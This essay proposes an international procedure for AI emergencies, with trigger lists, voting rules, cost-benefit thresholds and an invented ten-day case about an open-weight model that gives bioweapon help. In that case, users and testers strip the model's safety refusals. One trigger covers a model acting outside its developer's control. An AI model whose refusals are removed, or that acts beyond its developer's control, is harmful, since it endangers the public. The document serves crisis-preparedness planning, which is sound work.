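In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) asked which preparations would help in any crisis. They did not rank crises by likelihood, because experts disagree too widely about AI. Britain's risk register ranked pandemic influenza first from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not account for COVID-19 spreading through people without symptoms.

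The team collected scenarios of four kinds: hacking, biological threats, loss of control and concentration of power. Within each kind, it varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, giving eight combinations. It then rated actions a government might take, such as containing a model's deployment. Raters first asked whether the action applied, whether the government could take it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then scored how well it would work and how much harm it would do to others.

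Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule a government might use to set priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to stop a crisis decisively. Mobilising institutions met that test in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing deployment.

The pilot rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and the research team assigned the ratings itself. The team calls the results preliminary and does not hold strongly to the ranking. Rating the other 52 capabilities could change the order. The contrast between coordination and containment is still plausible, because a meeting helps in almost any crisis but rarely ends one. An AI body would need a reliable link between its meetings and the agencies that can restrict a model.

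### The parts of a procedure

Suppose 20 states set up a coordinating body with a director and a small permanent staff. The numbers in its rules, and in the calculations and example below, are illustrative.

A duty officer answers the phone at any hour, opens a file on each report and can convene experts, but cannot declare an emergency. Every member state and large developer keeps a matching contact, which must be a staffed post so that no state misses a call because of one unread email, as Italy did in January 2020.

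The trigger list tells the duty officer when to call the experts:

1. Credible tests show that a model gives substantial help with a weapon that could kill many people.
2. Someone has stolen the weights of a model with such abilities.
3. A model is acting on other people's systems outside its developer's control.
4. AI-assisted attacks with a common cause have hit hospitals, power or payments in at least two states.
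5. The duty officer sees a comparable danger that is not on the list and gives a written reason.

The first entry does not require a victim or a real user, unlike the weapons trigger in Gomez and colleagues' framework. The last is included because lists can be too narrow. A doctor in Codogno, for example, had to break Italy's testing rule to find the COVID-19 outbreak there. None of the entries depends on a company's own danger threshold, because the company can change it. Zhang and colleagues note that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

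The body appoints a technical panel of 30 specialists in biology, hacking and model testing, with five on call each week. They must meet within four hours and advise on how likely the danger is and which measures would help. The body publishes their names and financial interests when it appoints them, to avoid the distrust that WHO's secrecy caused in 2009.

The director alone can make a provisional declaration, as WHO's Director-General did for Ebola in May 2026 before a committee had met. Before the declaration takes effect, the director phones the governments most directly affected, but the calls must take no more than two hours.

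A declaration starts measures at one of three levels, a choice that WHO's committee lacked in January 2020.

| Level | Open-weight model | Hosted model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warn | Governments receive a confidential alert, and likely targets take precautions | The same, and the provider searches its records for misuse | The director |
| 2. Limit | Hosting sites remove the main copies, and cloud companies stop offering the model | The provider blocks dangerous uses or admits only approved users | The director, provisionally |
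| 3. Stop | States ban companies from using or sharing the model | The provider suspends the model | A majority of member states |

National agencies carry out the measures, since the body has no power over companies. Each state declares in advance which agency would act at each level and under what law. States can restrict the use of software even when they cannot recall it. When the open-source AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, according to Zhang and colleagues.

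The body shares information in three versions. Only the panel and two or three laboratories receive the full evidence, including the questions that produced dangerous answers. Member states learn which model is involved, what kind of danger it poses and what to do. The public receives a shorter notice. WHO's first COVID-19 alert also had one version for governments and another for the public.

### Letting states overrule the director

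Member states have 48 hours to review a provisional declaration, which stands unless at least 11 of the 20 reject it. The EU's urgent acts follow the same principle.

A unanimity rule would block most measures, even popular ones. If each of the 20 states independently agrees with probability 0.95, the chance that all agree is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Under the rejection rule, the measure fails only if 11 or more states oppose it. Each opposes it with probability 0.05, so the chance of failure is the sum of C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ for k from 11 to 20, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 20 states. The sum is about one in two billion.

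| Chance that each state agrees | All 20 agree | Fewer than 11 reject |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | Almost 100% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 98% |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 59% |

Allied governments often vote together, so their decisions are not independent. If all 20 states always voted alike, either rule would let the measure stand 95 per cent of the time in the first case. The advantage of the rejection rule therefore depends on how much states' votes differ.

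The last row of the table shows that, under that rule, a measure that splits the members evenly would stay in force more often than not. That is tolerable for a few days but not for a year, so the declaration lapses after seven days unless 11 states vote to renew it. If the states were evenly divided, they would renew it only 41 per cent of the time. The director cannot extend it alone, whereas WHO's Directors-General extended their polio recommendations on their own authority for more than a decade.

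Within 30 days of the end of the emergency, the body publishes what it knew at each decision, how each state voted and what the measures cost. It leaves out only details that would help an attacker. WHO set a useful example in 2022 by publishing both sides' arguments on mpox.

The body also rehearses the procedure twice a year, with a different danger each time. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of 15 American national planning scenarios were about terrorism, which skewed the government's list of the capabilities it needed.

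### When to act before the facts are in

The director has to decide while the danger is still uncertain. A simple rule is to act provisionally when p × B exceeds C, where p is the chance that the danger is real, B is the harm avoided by not waiting, and C is the harm done by a short restriction that turns out to be mistaken. Dividing C by B gives the threshold that p must exceed to justify acting.

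Suppose a model that really is dangerous would cause €2 billion of harm on average. The table shows how the threshold changes with the measure and the day.

| Measure (illustrative figures) | Share of harm avoided | B | C | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay an open-weight release by a week | 80% | €1,600 million | €10 million | 0.6% |
| Remove the main copies on day 3 | 5% | €100 million | €10 million | 10% |
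| Remove the main copies on day 10 | 1% | €20 million | €10 million | 50% |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA more strictly, from day 3 or 10 | 20% | €400 million | €4 million | 1% |
| Block a hosted model's biology answers on day 3 | 50% | €1,000 million | €5 million | 0.5% |
| Suspend a hosted model on day 3 | 70% | €1,400 million | €140 million | 10% |

A suspicion that justifies delaying a model's release may not justify removing the model ten days later, because removal achieves so little by then. Precautions that take little effort and do not depend on controlling the weights remain worthwhile for much longer.

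C arises only if the danger turns out not to be real, so the exact condition is that p × B exceeds (1 − p) × C. The simpler rule is a little stricter than this when the threshold is low and much stricter when it is high. On day 10, the exact threshold for removing the main copies would be 33 per cent instead of 50.

Nobody can estimate the harm from a biological weapon precisely, and a large enough B would justify restricting almost any model on a rumour. The director may therefore use the rule only after credible evidence meets an entry on the trigger list. The calculation is most useful for comparing measures, since an error in the total harm affects them all alike.

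### Ten days with an open-weight model

In the earlier invented example, a developer publishes a model's weights on 1 February 2027 (day 0). Under the EU Code, the AI Office might receive the developer's updated risk report on day 24.

On day 0 the body's testers download the model and ask it their standard questions about weapons. It refuses to answer most of them and stays below the trigger. Because users can often undo such refusals, the testers start retraining a copy to answer, which will take until day 5.

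At nine in the morning on day 3, a university laboratory phones the duty officer. Its staff have already removed the model's refusals, and two biologists there think the model's answers would help someone make a biological weapon. The duty officer confirms the caller's identity, matches the report to the first entry on the trigger list and summons the panel. The developer gets 24 hours to send its own safety tests, the same time a state has under WHO's rules to answer a request for verification.

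The five experts on call meet at one o'clock. They have only 40 of the model's answers and cannot yet tell how much of the content is already in textbooks. Their estimates of p range from 5 to 40 per cent, but they need to agree only on whether p exceeds the threshold for each measure. All five put it above 1 per cent, the threshold for stricter DNA screening, and four put it above 10 per cent, the threshold for removing the main copies.

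The director then phones the developer's home government and the states where the main hosting sites and cloud companies are based. The home government objects that nobody has been hurt. At five o'clock the director declares a provisional emergency and starts measures at levels 1 and 2. Users will soon notice that the model's page is gone, so the public notice names the model and gives day 10 as the expiry date. It mentions a possible biological risk but gives no details.

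By the evening of day 4, agencies in 14 states have reached the companies concerned. Three other states find that their laws require evidence of a breach, so they can only ask companies to cooperate. The main hosting sites remove the original files, but if the model has spread as fast as DeepSeek-R1 did, several hundred derived versions will exist by the end of the week. Companies that make DNA to order start checking new customers by hand. The developer sends its test results, but it ran all the tests with the model's refusals in place.

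On day 5, six states, including the developer's home state, vote to reject the declaration. It stands because rejection requires 11 votes. The same day, the body's testers finish retraining their copy and get answers much like the university's.

A second laboratory, outside the home countries of the developer and the university, spends days 5 to 8 comparing the answers with published research. It finds that most of them repeat public material. One goes further but contains an error that would probably cause a beginner to fail. The laboratory cannot rule out that a more persistent user would get a correct version. On day 8 the panel lowers its estimate of p to 5 per cent.

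The developer presents its case to the member states on day 9. On day 10 the states let the level 2 measures lapse, because removing the main copies would now be worthwhile only if p were above 50 per cent. Thirteen states vote to continue the DNA screening for another 30 days, since its threshold is only 1 per cent. If the second laboratory had instead raised the estimate to 80 per cent, the states could have kept the copies offline and moved to level 3.

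The restriction at level 2 was probably a mistake, and the developer and its users lost a week of normal access. But DNA suppliers were on alert 20 days before the AI Office would have received the developer's report. The procedure also gave the body two sets of independent tests, so it could respond faster if someone found a way around the model's error.

### What changes for a hosted model

If the developer had offered the same model only as a hosted service, its provider could have blocked all answers about dangerous biology within hours of the declaration. The block would have covered every user and left the rest of the service running. Blocking these answers by mistake would do much less harm than suspending the whole model by mistake, so far less suspicion is enough to justify it.

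Besides judging what a user might learn, the panel could use the provider's records to find out whether anyone had asked the model similar questions and whether the answers had worked. The provider would search the records itself and pass details of suspicious users to the police in its own country. The body would need only the number of cases and the evidence relevant to the danger, which would limit how much private information it holds.

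Ending the measures is simpler too. The provider can restore access first for approved biologists, then for everyone, and tighten the controls again if new evidence appears. Gruetzemacher warns against relaxing containment of a hostile AI system before neutralising the threat, because the system could resume where it left off. For a hosted model, the same caution means keeping the block until the provider has shown that its new safeguards work.

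The drawback is dependence on one company and its home government. If they refuse to act, other states can restrict access only within their own markets. A dangerous open-weight model has many copies, but each state can at least deal with the hosting sites and cloud companies on its own territory.

### False alarms and misuse against rivals

At a threshold of 10 per cent, up to nine in ten restrictions could prove mistaken even if the panel estimated every risk correctly. This is acceptable under the rule because ten week-long removals at €10 million each would cost €100 million, the same as the harm avoided in the one case where the danger was real. But the rule doesn't account for companies and governments taking each new alarm less seriously than the last.

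The body can include this loss of trust in C and publish how often its estimates prove right. If most suspicions rated at 30 per cent prove unfounded, the panel's estimates are about right, but if all of them prove unfounded over several years, the panel has been too pessimistic. Punishing the director for an honest mistake could delay the next declaration, as criticism of the 2009 pandemic declaration may have delayed the one for Ebola.

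States could also misuse the procedure to damage a rival's company. A government might report a competitor's model just before its launch, and ten allies in a body of 20 could prevent the other ten from rejecting the declaration. One safeguard is that the second laboratory must come from a country with no stake in the dispute. If the model is open-weight, anyone can repeat the test. The renewal vote is another safeguard, because ten allies are too few to extend the measure beyond a week.

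A week can still be costly if it delays a product launch. If the review finds that a state knowingly submitted false evidence, the body could compensate the developer and recover the money from that state. The body should not have the power to restrict financial flows, which the World Internet Conference proposed in 2025. This power would do little to contain files that people are already copying for free, and a rival could use it to harm a company's whole business.

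### Leaks, absent powers and copied weights

Only the panel and a few laboratories see the full evidence, because a warning can spread the danger it describes. If a confidential alert contained the questions that produced dangerous answers, and each of 20 governments had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 per cent. With three laboratories instead, it would be about 3 per cent. This means most governments have to trust a finding they cannot check, so the body should let each member nominate a laboratory and choose among the nominees by lot.

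Attackers can learn which model to look for from even a vague public notice. The body can delay the notice for a few days if the public cannot see the measure, as with stricter checks on DNA orders, but it cannot plausibly do so after removing a popular model from the main hosting sites.

The absence of the United States or China would weaken the procedure much more. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the US sees little reason to accept international limits on its companies, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights. They also conclude from earlier crises that cooperation is least likely when people dispute the cause or can blame a particular actor. An emergency over one country's model would probably involve both dispute and blame.

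A body without the United States and China could still warn its members and coordinate DNA screening at suppliers in their countries. But Hugging Face is an American company, so without US support the body would have to rely on the company to remove a model voluntarily. A hosted American or Chinese model would remain available wherever members had not blocked it.

Both governments could take part in a limited way without becoming members. Microsoft and the Beijing-based World Internet Conference both recommend contact points, compatible incident reports and cross-border exercises. The duty officer would then have a contact in each capital with the authority to answer an urgent question.

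*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of the year's incidents with AI agents, describes a small precedent for agreeing on procedures between countries with difficult relations. Israeli and Jordanian emergency workers rehearsed their response to a simulated earthquake and developed a joint operating procedure. Washington and Beijing would probably find it harder to rehearse an incident involving one of their own companies' models, because a model, unlike an earthquake, has an owner to protect.

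No procedure can recall weights that people have copied. In the ten-day example, the most useful lasting measure was to monitor the supply of DNA, which a user would need whichever copy of the model they had. After the release of a model good at hacking, the equivalent would be patches and help for the most exposed hospitals and firms. The body should therefore prepare such measures, including agreements with suppliers, for each kind of danger on its trigger list.

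The body would gain even more by acting before publication, when much weaker evidence justifies a delay. Developers of the strongest open-weight models could give it two weeks' notice and a copy of the model to test under secure conditions. Smaller developers would be exempt, which would address Microsoft's concern about rules they cannot follow. A developer in a country outside the body could ignore the request, and then the ten days would start when the model was uploaded.
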